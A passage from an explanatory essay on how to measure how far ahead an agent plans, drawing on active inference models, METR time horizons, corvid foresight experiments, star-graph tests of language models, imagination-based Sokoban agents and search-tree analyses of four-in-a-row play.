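where a is an action. The last term is an average over everything the system might observe after the action, and over what it expects itself to do in response to each observation. It contains the same formula one step later, which contains it again, until the search reaches its depth. *Branching Time Active Inference* (2021) describes the calculation as adding the cost of the present step to the expected cost from the next step onward, with the recursion starting at the horizon and running backward. The reward-based equivalent is the Bellman equation, in which the value of a place is the best available sum of the next reward and the discounted value of the place it leads to. Friston and colleagues note the similarity, and say the difference is that their scheme works with beliefs about states while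 the Bellman equation works directly with states.

A small change to the two routes shows why self-prediction matters. Suppose the right-hand route now ends in four doors, with the 3 behind one of them, and a sign on the way shows which. Two planners, both with a depth of three, can then choose different routes. The first fixes its actions in advance, so it has to choose a door before it sees the sign. Each plan that goes right has a one in four chance of winning 3, an average of 0.75, so this planner goes left for the 1. The second predicts its own later beliefs, including that it will have read the sign by the time it chooses a door. It therefore expects the full 3 and goes right.

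A planner that fixes its actions in advance but minimises expected free energy might still go right, because reading the sign would reduce its uncertainty. It doesn't account for how the information would help it choose a door, so it would rate an equally informative sign about something useless just as highly.

Friston and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a simulated rat. One arm of a maze held a reward, another held a punishment, and a third held a cue that showed which arm had the reward and was right 95 per cent of the time. The rat had two moves in each of 32 trials. After the first couple of trials, the reward was always on the left. A rat with a depth of two visited the cue until it was sure of this, and began going straight to the left arm at trial 16. A rat with a depth of one also visited the cue, though with less confidence, and switched at trial 10. Scoring the rats by how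 soon they stopped checking the cue would therefore rank the shallower one higher.

The difference became obvious when the cue was made slightly unpleasant, with a penalty of 1. The rat with a depth of two still went to the cue first, but the other rat, which looked no further than the cue, stayed at the start for the whole experiment. Finding out which of two equally likely arms holds the reward is worth at most ln 2, or about 0.69, in information. That is less than the penalty, so the shallower rat had no reason to visit the cue. The deeper rat also counted the reward that the cue would let it collect. This experiment doesn't show how much of the difference comes from looking further and how much from the deeper rat's ability to predict its own beliefs, but the four-door case separates the two.

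A planner can also be wrong about how it will choose later. Suppose the first room of the original right-hand route has a side exit with an immediate reward of 0.5, and the system has time to plan three steps ahead at the junction but only one step ahead once it is moving. If it assumes that it will always plan as carefully as it does at the junction, it goes right, expecting 3. In the first room, it compares 0 for carrying on with 0.5 for leaving, so it leaves with half the reward it could have had on the left. A system that could predict this later choice would go left. In this case, looking further ahead with a poor self-model leads to a worse choice than looking one step ahead.

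### What limits depth

One limit on counterfactual depth is the branching in Friston's decision tree. Three options at each of five steps give 243 action sequences, or 7,776 branches if each action can have two results.

Friston and colleagues keep the search manageable by abandoning a branch when the probability of an action or an outcome falls below 1 in 16. This lets the system look further along likely branches, but its depth then varies from branch to branch. The system also ignores rare outcomes, however far ahead it looks. If a plan had a 5 per cent chance of disaster at the next step, the disaster would be left out of the score because its probability is below the threshold.

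Another method is dynamic programming, which starts at the horizon and works backward, keeping one score for each state at each step. *On efficient computation in active inference* (2023) contrasts it with the forward tree search of *Sophisticated Inference*. In a maze of 64 squares with five possible moves, there are 390,625 sequences of eight moves, but dynamic programming needs only 64 × 5 × 8 = 2,560 evaluations. This reduction depends on being able to list the states. A system with uncertainty about its current state would need a score for every belief it might have, and there are infinitely many possible beliefs.

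Errors in the world model also limit depth, and more computing power doesn't remove them. If each predicted step has a 95 per cent chance of being right, and one wrong step spoils everything after it, then a ten-step prediction has a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, chance of being right throughout. The chance drops below a half at the fourteenth step. With 99 per cent accuracy, it stays above a half until step 69. Real errors can do less damage than this, as when two of them cancel out, or more, as when one mistake takes the simulation into situations unlike any the model has learned from. A program that searches fifty steps ahead with a poor model has very little useful foresight, so a figure for depth should come with an estimate of how accurate the predictions are at that distance.

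A planner that allows for such errors will look impatient. Suppose it expects each step to succeed with probability p and expects no reward after a failed step. Going left is then worth p and going right is worth 3p³, so going right is better only if p is above about 0.58, the same threshold as for the discount factor. An observer who sees only the choice can't tell whether the system cares little about later rewards or doubts it will get them.

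A system can reach a goal that is more moves away than its planning depth. Friston and colleagues put a simulated rat in an eight-by-eight maze in which some squares gave a mild shock and the rat preferred squares nearer the centre. With a depth of three or less, the rat got stuck behind a barrier of shock squares close to the centre, because every short excursion looked worse than staying put. With a depth of four, it took the shortest route to the centre, which was eight moves long. Because it planned again after each move, it only needed to see far enough ahead to find a way round the next obstacle. Its preferences also helped, because it could use them to judge whether it had got closer by the end of each four-step simulation, much as it could have used a learned estimate.

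### Why task length is not depth

The best-known measure of how long a task an AI system can handle is the 50 per cent time horizon. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the time that humans typically take to complete tasks on which a system has a 50 per cent chance of success. It therefore measures human working time, not how far ahead the system plans. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the figure indicates how difficult a task is, not how long a system can act on its own. When AI agents succeed at a task, they are typically several times faster than people.

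To calculate an AI agent's time horizon, METR has skilled people attempt most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the agent on the tasks, fits a curve to its success rate against the human times, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. Length explains only part of what makes a task hard. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

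METR published its newest results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its earlier tasks had become unreliable for measuring horizons above 16 hours, and the update adds much longer ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), citing The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, but they indicate the scale of current horizons.

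An agent can complete a week-long task without looking a week ahead, so we can't conclude that GPT-6 Astra looks that far ahead. METR describes a typical long task as repeatedly debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems. Suppose a forty-hour task consists of 160 repairs that each take a person fifteen minutes. An agent can run the program, read the error, fix it and repeat. It needs to remember what it has already tried, but it never has to look further ahead than the next test. Like the rat in the maze, it can reach a distant goal through a series of short plans.

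Such an agent does need to be reliable. If any bad repair ruined the whole task, the agent would have to get each repair right about 99.6 per cent of the time to have an even chance of completing all 160. At 99.1 per cent, it would have an even chance of completing only 80. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the time horizon, even if the agent looks no further ahead. Real agents can undo mistakes, so they need not be this reliable. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

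The horizon also changes with the kind of work, even within one company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026 its agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from company data that agents reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for flawed tasks and tool errors. An 80 per cent threshold always gives a shorter horizon than a 50 per cent one, so his figures can't be compared directly with a working week. Still, the results vary too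 much to treat any of these figures as a fixed property of a system, let alone as its depth.

The length of a task doesn't show how far ahead a system must plan. A chess problem that takes a person two minutes may require searching five moves ahead, while copying out a long document by hand takes days and requires almost no search. Some long tasks do require looking far ahead. If a programmer chooses a way of storing data on Monday that will make the program fail on Thursday, when it is too late to change it, replanning every fifteen minutes won't help. Success at a long task is evidence of long look-ahead only when an early choice is hard to reverse, its consequences arrive late, and the system couldn't have learned the right choice from earlier attempts.

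## Testing behaviour with delayed consequences

A long task may contain only a few choices that require foresight among hundreds that don't. A tester can isolate such a choice in a small task, where an attractive first step is a mistake only because of something that happens n steps later. A myopic system takes the attractive step, while a system that looks at least n steps ahead avoids it. The tester can then estimate the system's depth by raising n until the system starts to fail.

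A few changes turn the two routes into such a test. Going left still gives a reward of 1 immediately, but the reward of 3 on the right can now come at any step from the second to the tenth. The tester gives the system a map of each maze, since a system can't foresee what it has no information about.

The map must be the only way to find the answer. Every maze has to be new, because a system that has walked a maze before may have a cached value for going right. The prize also can't always be behind the same kind of door, or the system could find it by looking for that door. If taking the 1 is always a mistake, a system can learn to refuse it and will then succeed at every n without looking ahead. The right-hand route should therefore be empty in about half of the mazes, so that going left is correct there.

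A myopic system scores 0 per cent in the mazes with a prize and 100 per cent in the empty ones. Its overall score is 50 per cent, the same as a system that guesses, so the tester should report scores for the two kinds of maze separately. Longer routes also need larger maps, so a system might fail at eight steps because it loses its place in the map. To check this, the tester can add side rooms to a short maze until its map is as large as a long maze's.

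Researchers who study animals have had to meet similar requirements with subjects that can't read a map or explain a choice.

### Breakfast for scrub-jays

Western scrub-jays hide spare food and come back for it later. *Planning for the future by western scrub-jays* (Raby, Alexis, Dickinson and colleagues, 2007) tested whether the birds hide food where they will need it. According to *Time in mind* (2026), a review of research on time and memory, the birds first got to know two bedrooms, always receiving breakfast in one and never in the other. During this phase they had only powdered food, which they couldn't store, so they had no chance to learn that storing food in the room without breakfast was useful.

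Then, one evening, the researchers gave the birds whole items without warning. The eight birds stored an average of about 16.3 items in the room without breakfast and about 5.4 in the other. Chance would produce a difference that large about one time in fifty. Because there was only one test evening, the birds could not have learned where to store the food during the test.

The birds could still have been following a simpler rule, such as storing food wherever they had been hungry. A second experiment, described in *Episodic memory in animals?* (2025), makes that less likely. The birds got peanuts for breakfast in one room and kibble in the other, so they did not go hungry in either. According to *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (2021), jays in such experiments store more of a food in the place where it will be missing.

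A bird could also pass both experiments without predicting the next morning if it followed a rule of storing more of any food wherever that food had been scarce. Experimenters could separate the two explanations by letting the birds see, just once, that the breakfasts had changed rooms. A bird that followed past scarcity would keep favouring the old room for a while, whereas a bird that predicted the next morning could switch that evening.

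The results also come from only eight birds and need more support. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* (2024) reports that Canada jays did not store food in this way, and that researchers have failed to replicate some of the work on planning in animals. If the scrub-jays did anticipate breakfast, they planned a whole night ahead, but the plan involved only one decision.

### Acting for a need that is not there yet

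An animal can pass a test of foresight without having any if its present need favours the same choice as its future need. A hungry animal that stores food, for example, may do so only because it is hungry now. The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis holds that only humans can override a current desire to satisfy a future one. It is often read as a threshold for foresight, but it also suggests a way to design tests, in which present and future needs favour different choices.

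Suppose a bird eats peanuts until it wants no more, then chooses whether to store peanuts or kibble for the morning, when it will want peanuts again and there will be plenty of kibble anyway. The bird will store the kibble if it acts on its present appetite, but the peanuts if it anticipates tomorrow's. The present appetite corresponds to the reward of 1 on the left-hand route.

*Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* lists scrub-jays, Eurasian jays and squirrel monkeys among the animals that appear to pass tests of this kind, and rats and rhesus macaques among those that appear to fail. It adds that critics do not accept these successes as human-like foresight.

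The same design works for a machine. A robot that goes to its charger when its battery drops below 20 per cent is responding to a present need. If it charges at 60 per cent because the next job is unusually long, something about the future has affected its choice, though the tester would still have to check that it isn't following a fixed rule about long jobs. The test gives only a yes-or-no result because it doesn't vary n.

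### Stones and bottle caps for ravens

Sceptics suspected that corvids, the family of jays, crows and ravens, might have evolved an ability to plan only for storing food. In *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) therefore chose tasks that ravens don't do in the wild. Their birds learned to open a box with a stone of the right size and to trade a token to a person for food. Five ravens took part, four in each task.

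Before the test, each bird either saw the baited box but had no stone, or met the person but had no token. An hour later, in a different place, it chose from a tray with the useful object and three useless ones. The box or the person appeared 15 minutes after that. On average, the birds chose and used the stone in 11 of 14 trials. They picked the token 143 times out of 144 and exchanged about 78 per cent of the tokens they took. When the delay was 17 hours, they succeeded in 89 per cent of the stone trials and 96 per cent of the token trials.

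Kabadayi and Osvath then added to the tray a piece of food that the bird could eat at once. The ravens always took this food when the tray held no stone or token. When the tray held one, they chose it over the food about 73 per cent of the time in both tasks, and could use it to get better food 15 minutes later. In a final experiment, they could get the better food right away, and they chose the stone or token every time. Kabadayi and Osvath argue that the birds were considering the delay, because an object they simply liked would have been equally attractive with or without it.

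They also stress that the birds chose the useful object in all eight of their first trials, before any of them could have formed a habit in the test. Seventeen hours is a long delay, but the task has only two steps, taking the object and using it. The experiments varied the delay but not the number of steps.

### The associative reply

Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, simulated the raven experiments with a learner that cannot imagine a future at all. The model comes from his earlier work with colleagues, *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* (2016). When behaviour B in situation S leads to situation S′, the learner updates two stored numbers:

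$$\Delta v_{S\to B}=\alpha\,(u_{S'}+w_{S'}-v_{S\to B})\qquad \Delta w_{S}=\alpha\,(u_{S'}+w_{S'}-w_{S})$$

Here v is the value of the behaviour, w is the value a situation has acquired through experience, u is a situation's inborn value, and α is the learning rate. Food has an inborn value, and the stone and the box acquire value from the food they lead to, much as cached values spread back along the right-hand route. Psychologists call this conditioned reinforcement.

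In Lind's simulations, α is 0.2, the good food is worth 6, the small piece of food on the tray is worth 2, and every behaviour starts with a value of 1. If we ignore the model's small penalty for each action and assume that the box starts with no acquired value, the first success gives the box a value of 1.2. Some of that value passes back to "take the object" on the next trial. After six trials, taking the object is worth about 2.3, more than the small food. After 35 trials, the number of practice exchanges the ravens had with the token, it is worth almost 6. Under the model's choice rule, the token is then about 55 times as likely to be chosen as the small food.

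Lind ran 500 simulated ravens through the experiments and reproduced the main pattern. The simulated ravens chose the useful object far more often than chance, did worse with a long delay and a temptation, and did almost perfectly without the delay. Lind explains the near-perfect scores without assuming that the ravens have any sense of time. The no-delay experiment came last, after many rewards, and a correct choice in it led straight to food. A simpler model without acquired values never learned to prefer the useful objects, and it took the small food reward more and more often.

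The first trials don't settle whether the ravens were planning, because the birds had already learned the value of the objects in practice. Osvath himself had made a similar point with Persson in *Great apes can defer exchange* (2013). They wrote that extensive training with a token doesn't suit a test of planning, because associative learning can't then be ruled out. They also noted that the chimpanzees in an earlier experiment failed to save tokens despite such training, so training alone doesn't guarantee success.

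The model only partly matched the birds. Simulated ravens almost never took the small food when they could have the token, whereas real ravens did so in more than a quarter of the trials. The model also did worse than the birds with the stone, perhaps because it started without their extensive experience of objects and people. Lind's result therefore leaves open whether ravens plan, but it shows that an animal could get similar scores with no counterfactual depth.

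### Controls that answer the reply

Lind recommends testing without rewards, so that the animals cannot learn during the test. The scrub-jay test, which took place on a single evening, came close to this. But animals in an unrewarded test can still choose based on preferences from training, so the objects on offer should also have similar histories of reward.

Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020) based a test on that idea in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*. The team, which included researchers who had disagreed about earlier results, registered the design in advance. The crows learned to get food with each of three tools: a stick for a tube, a stone for a collapsing platform and a hook for a food dispenser.

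The crows then learned the order of events with the tube alone. They saw the tube baited, chose from a tray five minutes later, and got access to the tube ten minutes after that. Refusing the immediate food was not always correct. When the tube held meat and the tray held a bit of apple, the crows did best to take the stick and wait, but when the foods were swapped, they did best to take the meat at once.

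In the test, the crows saw the platform or the dispenser instead, in alternating trials. A crow that chose by past reward would have taken the stick, which had been the most useful tool in the preceding weeks of practice. Four of the nine crows that began training reached this stage. One chose the correct tool in 9 of 10 trials, two in 7, and one in 3. With five objects on the tray, a crow that guessed would get 7 or more right less than 0.1 per cent of the time. The crows never chose the apple or the ball, so they may have been choosing among only three tools, but a crow guessing among three would still get that many right only about 2 per cent of the time.

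This is better evidence than the ravens provide, because a tool's value didn't indicate whether the crow would need it. But the crows already knew that stones work the platform, so seeing the platform might have made them prefer stones for the next few minutes, even if they weren't thinking of a later visit. Boeckle and colleagues think an associative explanation is unlikely, given the delays, but they don't exclude it. They suggest visibly removing or destroying the apparatus before the crow chooses. A crow with a lingering preference for stones would still take the stone, while a crow that anticipated the visit would take the apple. Testers could use this form of revaluation test on the ravens too.

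### A graph with a fixed number of steps

None of these animal experiments fixes the number of steps and then raises it. Researchers can do this with language models, which can attempt thousands of new written puzzles. But a model that writes out its reasoning can start each step from the one it has just written. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measured how far models can plan without writing anything down, in a single forward pass (one run of the input through the network's layers).

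The puzzle is a star-shaped graph in which several branches of equal length lead out from a centre. The model receives a shuffled list of the links between randomly numbered nodes, along with the numbers of the centre and of a target at the end of one branch. It must name only the first node on the path from the centre to the target. For example, if the centre is 4, the target is 7, and the list includes 4–9, 9–2 and 2–7, the answer is 9. The model can find this by tracing back from 7 to 2 and from 2 to 9.

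The depth is the number of links between the centre and the target. Nothing near the centre distinguishes the right branch, so a model that cannot connect the centre to the target can only guess. Xu and colleagues start at three links because a two-link puzzle requires no lookahead, since the answer is the node next to the target in the list.

With k branches, guessing succeeds 1/k of the time, so they convert accuracy into a skill score:

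$$\text{skill}=\frac{\text{accuracy}-1/k}{1-1/k}$$

Skill is measured on a scale from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect performance. Xu and colleagues credit a model with a depth if its skill is clearly above 0 for at least one number of branches. A guessing model would meet this standard about once in 100,000 attempts.

A small network trained from scratch reached a depth of three. Larger models were fine-tuned, which means giving an already trained model further training on the task. Of these, Qwen 2.5-7B reached three, Qwen 2.5-32B and Qwen 3-8B reached four, and Qwen 3-32B and GPT-4o reached five. GPT-5.4 was tested without fine-tuning, because OpenAI doesn't offer this to outsiders. It reached five from the question alone and seven when the prompt included three solved examples. Seven is the highest result in this experiment, but OpenAI has released stronger models since, so the limit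 may be higher today.

Larger models improved much more in breadth than in depth. The small network failed on puzzles with ten branches, even at three links. Qwen 2.5-7B, which has over four thousand times as many parameters, solved those puzzles perfectly, but both models failed at four links.

Deeper graphs are usually larger too, so Xu and colleagues tested whether depth or size caused the failures. GPT-4o failed on a graph of two six-link branches (13 nodes) but succeeded on one of ten three-link branches (31 nodes). The cause must therefore be depth, at least over this range of sizes.

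The exact figures depend on how many puzzles the researchers used, and they gave GPT-5.4 only 100 graphs for each number of branches. Without examples, its skill score at six links and ten branches corresponds to 25 correct answers. Guessing would give 10, and the standard required 26. Its skill scores for the other numbers of branches were also above zero. Altogether it got about 207 of 500 six-link graphs right, compared with about 138 expected from guessing. So it had some ability at six links, even though its official depth is five. A report of where success drops to chance should include the scores on either side of the drop and the number of trials.

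Models that Xu and colleagues trained on graphs of six, seven or eight links never did better than guessing, but some models trained on shorter graphs went on to solve graphs of up to eight links. The only feedback in training was whether the final answer was right, so a model that began with long graphs had almost nothing to guide it towards a method. A model that had found the method on shorter graphs could repeat its steps a few more times on longer ones. When Xu and colleagues instead taught language models to write out the path back from the target, the models solved twenty-link graphs after about 20 training updates. A tester should therefore say whether a depth figure was measured with or without written reasoning.

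Wrong answers can also show how far a model has planned. When the fine-tuned models failed on graphs deeper than those in their training, they often named a node on the correct branch, but too far along it. Such errors made up 95 per cent of Qwen 2.5-7B's total. The model had traced the path back from the target but stopped too soon. A model that does this scores below chance, although it has done more planning than one that guesses.

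A model can look ahead by tracing back from a target to the first step that leads there, without knowing where the other branches end. This planning has depth but almost no breadth, so success here doesn't show that the model can compare different outcomes.

### Traps in Sokoban and Pacman

The star graphs also lack tempting wrong moves, which are common in Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can never pull one back, so a push that looks like progress can make the puzzle unsolvable long before the player gets stuck.

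*Train an Imaginative Agent* (2026) presents Agima, a model that proposes a move, generates an image of the board it expects, and plans its next move from that image. The researchers trained it on puzzles with two boxes and tested it on puzzles with four. When it saw the real board only once every five moves, it solved 40 per cent of the test puzzles, compared with 2 per cent for a version that planned without images. Its success rate fell to 1 per cent when the researchers replaced its predicted images with blank ones, which shows that it was using its predictions.

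Two further sets of puzzles contain traps, and the model receives only the starting board. The Deadlock puzzles include legal pushes whose harm appears later, and the Structural Fork puzzles offer several legal choices, some of which lead to dead ends. The tests compare three versions of Agima. The first simulates a single plan. The branching version sometimes tries a different push, simulates the next board, and rejects the push if that board looks bad. The comparing version can simulate two whole plans before choosing. The table gives the percentage of 100 puzzles that each version solved.

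| Puzzles | No images | Single plan | Branching | Comparing plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlock, 2 boxes | 12 | 22 | 30 | 60 |
| Deadlock, 3 boxes | 5 | 39 | 39 | 48 |
| Deadlock, 4 boxes | 1 | 27 | 32 | 24 |
| Fork, 2 boxes | 15 | 87 | 84 | 93 |
| Fork, 3 boxes | 2 | 34 | 39 | 46 |
| Fork, 4 boxes | 1 | 22 | 32 | 22 |

Branching raised success on the four-box forks from 22 to 32 per cent. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because two equally good systems, each tested on a separate set of 100 puzzles, would differ by at least that much about one time in nine. The rise from 22 to 60 per cent on the two-box deadlocks is far too large to be due to chance.

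Despite its name, the branching version also searches only one step ahead. It imagines the immediate result of the alternative push, then uses a learned estimate of what comes later to recognise a hopeless board. The researchers had trained it with wall pushes known to be fatal, so some of its gain could come from recognising such pushes on sight. They could test this by blanking only the images of the rejected pushes.

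Comparing whole plans involves more real lookahead, and it helped most on the two-box deadlocks, where the harm comes late. It gave no benefit with four boxes, perhaps because errors in the imagined boards built up over the longer plans. The single-plan version's success on ordinary four-box puzzles fell from 40 to 15 per cent when it had to plan ten moves instead of five between looks at the real board.

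A test based on the game Pacman contains an even clearer trap. The player has to collect all the food without being caught by a ghost, and in the test mazes going to the nearer food first always leads to failure. On an eight-by-eight grid with four pieces of food, the single-plan version succeeded in 22 per cent of the mazes and the comparing version in 54 per cent.

These tests show that imagining more of the future helps, but they can't measure Agima's depth because the distance between the mistake and its consequence varies from puzzle to puzzle. The number of boxes can't stand in for that distance, since the single-plan version did better on deadlocks with three boxes than with two. If the researchers sorted the puzzles by how many moves of search it takes to discover that a push makes the puzzle unsolvable, they could plot success against n as Xu and colleagues did.

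### What failure and success establish

If a system fails at n steps, it had no usable depth of n on that task under those conditions. It may have more depth elsewhere, and it may have failed for a reason unrelated to planning. One of the ravens was too afraid of the box to take part in the stone task. Xu and colleagues could not measure Qwen 2.5-7B before fine-tuning because it kept writing out its reasoning when they told it not to. A tester should therefore include easy versions of the task, with one or two steps, to check that the system understands the task and is trying to solve it.

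Success is less conclusive. The system may have simulated n steps, but it may also have met the puzzle in training, learned a rule that works for the whole set, or stored a value for the right first step. One raven found a way to open the box without the stone. Her choices from the tray were then no longer evidence about planning, so Kabadayi and Osvath left her out of the later tests with the stone.

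A system that solves test puzzles no matter how many steps separate an action from its consequence may be looking far ahead, or it may have found a shortcut that the tester missed. If its success rate falls as the number of steps rises and nothing else about the puzzles changes, that is better evidence of lookahead, because most shortcuts would work equally well at any distance. This evidence is weaker if the system practised only on the shorter puzzles, since it may have learned their answers without learning to plan.

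## Estimating depth from moves and written reasoning

Tests with delayed consequences need puzzles in which the trap lies a known number of steps ahead, but an evaluator often has only a record of a player's moves in an ordinary game. The evaluator can still estimate depth by comparing several models of how the player might choose moves, differing only in how far they look ahead, to see which best predicts the recorded moves.

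Suppose a player with a map comes to ten new junctions like the earlier one, each with a reward of 1 on the left and a prize of 3 at the third step on the right, and goes right at eight of them. One choice model plans one step ahead and the other plans three, and each takes the route it rates lower one time in ten. Under the three-step model, the probability of this record is 0.9⁸ × 0.1², or about 0.004. Under the one-step model, it is 0.1⁸ × 0.9², which is about 530,000 times smaller. The three-step model therefore fits far better, even though it predicts two of the ten choices wrongly.

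This procedure can only select the best model from those on the list. If the player had walked these routes before, a learner with cached values would predict the record as well as the three-step planner, and the evaluator would miss this unless the list included such a learner.

*Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* applies the procedure to puzzles in which people collect gems. The researchers sorted the puzzles by the smallest planning depth that would solve them, from one to eight, and compared people's first plans with those of planners of each depth. In every group, the planner with the minimum required depth fit people's plans best. A fitted depth therefore describes how far a player looked ahead on particular problems, but the player may be able to look further.

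### People playing four-in-a-row

In most real games, nobody knows the minimum depth that a position requires. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) studied planning in one such game, four-in-a-row. Two players take turns placing pieces on any empty square of a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a line wins. The game has about 12 million billion unfinished positions, which leaves plenty of room for planning.

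Their choice model begins with a heuristic score, which is a quick estimate of how good a position is:

$$V(s)=\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(s,\text{self})-\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(s,\text{opponent})$$

Here s is the position, φ measures how much of a feature each player has, and w is that feature's weight. The features are closeness to the centre, two kinds of two-in-a-row, three-in-a-row with the fourth square open, and a completed four. The factor C scales the line patterns of the player who moves next, because that player can win at once with an open three-in-a-row, while the other player may be blocked first.

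The model then searches by scoring the position after each legal move, discarding moves that score far below the best, and extending the most promising line with the opponent's replies. It gives the original move the score of the reply that is worst for the player, on the assumption that the opponent will choose that reply. If another move now has a higher score, the model extends that one next. After each round, the search has a fixed probability of stopping. The model also overlooks some patterns at random, as people do.

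Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted the weights, the stopping probability and the model's other parameters to each person's moves. They then ran the fitted model on 5,482 positions and measured the average length of the line it considered best for both sides. This length is their measure of planning depth, and for most people it was between 4 and 6 plies, where a ply is one move by one player.

Several results support the idea that people search in this way. The model predicted 41 per cent of moves not used to fit it, on a board with up to 36 squares to choose from, and a version without the search predicted less accurately. The squares in its search also matched where people looked, including some squares that it reached only seven moves deep. When people had 20 seconds per move instead of 5, their fitted depth rose by about 0.6 plies. The model still doesn't capture everything predictable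 about people's moves. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* describes a way to estimate how much it misses, by training neural networks on a very large set of human moves to find out how predictable people are.

Thirty people then played five sessions, over which their depth rose by about one ply and their playing strength by 90 Elo points, enough to score about 63 per cent against their earlier selves. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns. Depth also rose with practice among 1,000 users of a mobile version. *Searching for answers* (2023), a commentary on these results, relates them to an old debate about whether expertise comes from recognising patterns or searching ahead. The two may be hard to separate, because experienced players were also better at remembering the important patterns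 on a board, which could let them search faster.

People with more time per move planned further ahead but played no better, apparently because they also overlooked more patterns.

The estimate of 4 to 6 plies may be too high. It exceeds what the players reported and what some earlier studies found. Because the model stops at random, it often keeps searching after its choice is settled, and those extra steps shouldn't count towards counterfactual depth. When van Opheusden and colleagues made the search stop once its choice was unlikely to change, the estimated depth fell, though it still rose with expertise.

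### Counting steps of text

Language models often write out their reasoning before they move, so an evaluator can look for planning in the text as well as in the moves. The length of the text is the easiest thing to measure, but it is a poor guide to depth.

In *Can LLMs Play Ô Ăn Quan?*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested three Llama models, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, on a traditional Vietnamese game in which players pick up the tokens from one position, drop them one by one around the board, and capture others. They defined planning depth as the number of steps a model generated per move. The largest model sometimes exceeded 250 steps, the middle one reached about 150, and the smallest mostly stayed below 100. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that larger models plan better.

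But these games lasted 25 rounds. Even if both players move in each round, a game has only 50 moves, so a model can't have looked 250 moves ahead. A model can write many steps about a single move, for example by describing where each token lands, and it can repeat itself or restate the rules. The extra steps didn't lead to more wins either. The 8-billion model won 38 per cent of its games against the 70-billion model, while a second copy of the 70-billion model won 34 per cent.

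Nguyen and colleagues also had another language model label each piece of reasoning as short-term or long-term. It labelled 65 per cent of the largest model's reasoning as long-term, compared with 23 per cent of the smallest model's. These percentages measure what the models wrote about, which may differ from how they chose their moves.

### Extracting the moves a language model considers

A better approach is to work out which future moves the text considers. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for four-in-a-row in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*. They chose the game partly because language models have probably seen much less of it than of chess. They held a tournament among 27 language models, counting the same model at two levels of reasoning effort as two, and each pair played four games, for a total of 1,404. Thirteen models, including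 GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, provided only summaries of their reasoning, so the researchers analysed the 9,696 complete reasoning traces from the other 14.

GPT-5 turned each trace into a search tree. If a model considers playing in one square and expects the opponent to block in another, the first move has a depth of one and the block has a depth of two. GPT-5 was instructed to include only moves that the text named. To check its work, a person drew the trees for 140 traces by hand. The person and GPT-5 agreed on the maximum depth in 98.6 per cent of traces and on the entire tree in 75 per cent, and a typical mismatch involved a single move. GPT-5 also found nearly as many deep moves as the person did, so it doesn't seem to have underestimated the models' depth by missing them.

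This check matters because counting every square named in a trace would have greatly overstated the number of moves considered. A program that counted this way found about 18 squares per trace, whereas the person found only about 6 moves under consideration. Most of the extra squares came from passages that described the board.

The maximum depth of a trace averaged 1.78 plies across the 14 models, and individual models ranged from 1.00 to 3.48. All of these are below the 4 to 6 plies that van Opheusden and colleagues inferred for people.

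Models with larger trees won more often. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, built larger trees and won more at high reasoning effort than at medium effort. Chen and colleagues used a regression to separate the effect of depth from that of breadth, meaning the number of first moves a model considered. Breadth predicted winning (coefficient 0.075, p = 0.0025), but depth did not (coefficient −0.015, p = 0.82).

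The finding about breadth is fairly strong, but the finding about depth is weak. There are only 14 data points, and models that searched more broadly also tended to search more deeply. The p value for depth implies a standard error of about 0.06, so the data don't rule out an effect of depth as large as the one they show for breadth.

### Four explanations of one move

A language model can write about a move four plies ahead without using it to decide what to play. To find out what the language models used, Chen and colleagues compared four choice models, each with the same kind of heuristic score as in the human study.

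Suppose a language model's reasoning mentions two possible moves, A and B. The heuristic gives the following scores from the language model's point of view:

- The position after A scores 2. The text considers two replies by the opponent, which lead to positions that score 1 and −2.
- The position after B scores 1. The text considers one reply, which leads to a score of −1, and then two possible answers to it, which lead to scores of 1 and 0.
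- The position after C, a legal move that the text never mentions, scores 3.

The full-tree model scores the ends of the lines and works backward. The opponent would answer A with the reply worth −2, so A is worth −2. After the reply to B, the language model could choose the answer worth 1, so B is worth 1. The full-tree model therefore ranks B above A.

The myopic model looks only at the positions directly after A and B. It compares 2 with 1 and prefers A.

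The discount model mixes a position's own score with the value passed back from the positions after it. A number γ between 0 and 1 sets the weight of the later positions, so the model is myopic when γ is 0 and uses the full tree when γ is 1. With γ at 0.5, A is worth half of 2 plus half of −2, which is 0. The position after the reply to B is worth half of −1 plus half of 1, which is also 0, so B is worth half of 1 plus half of 0, or 0.5.

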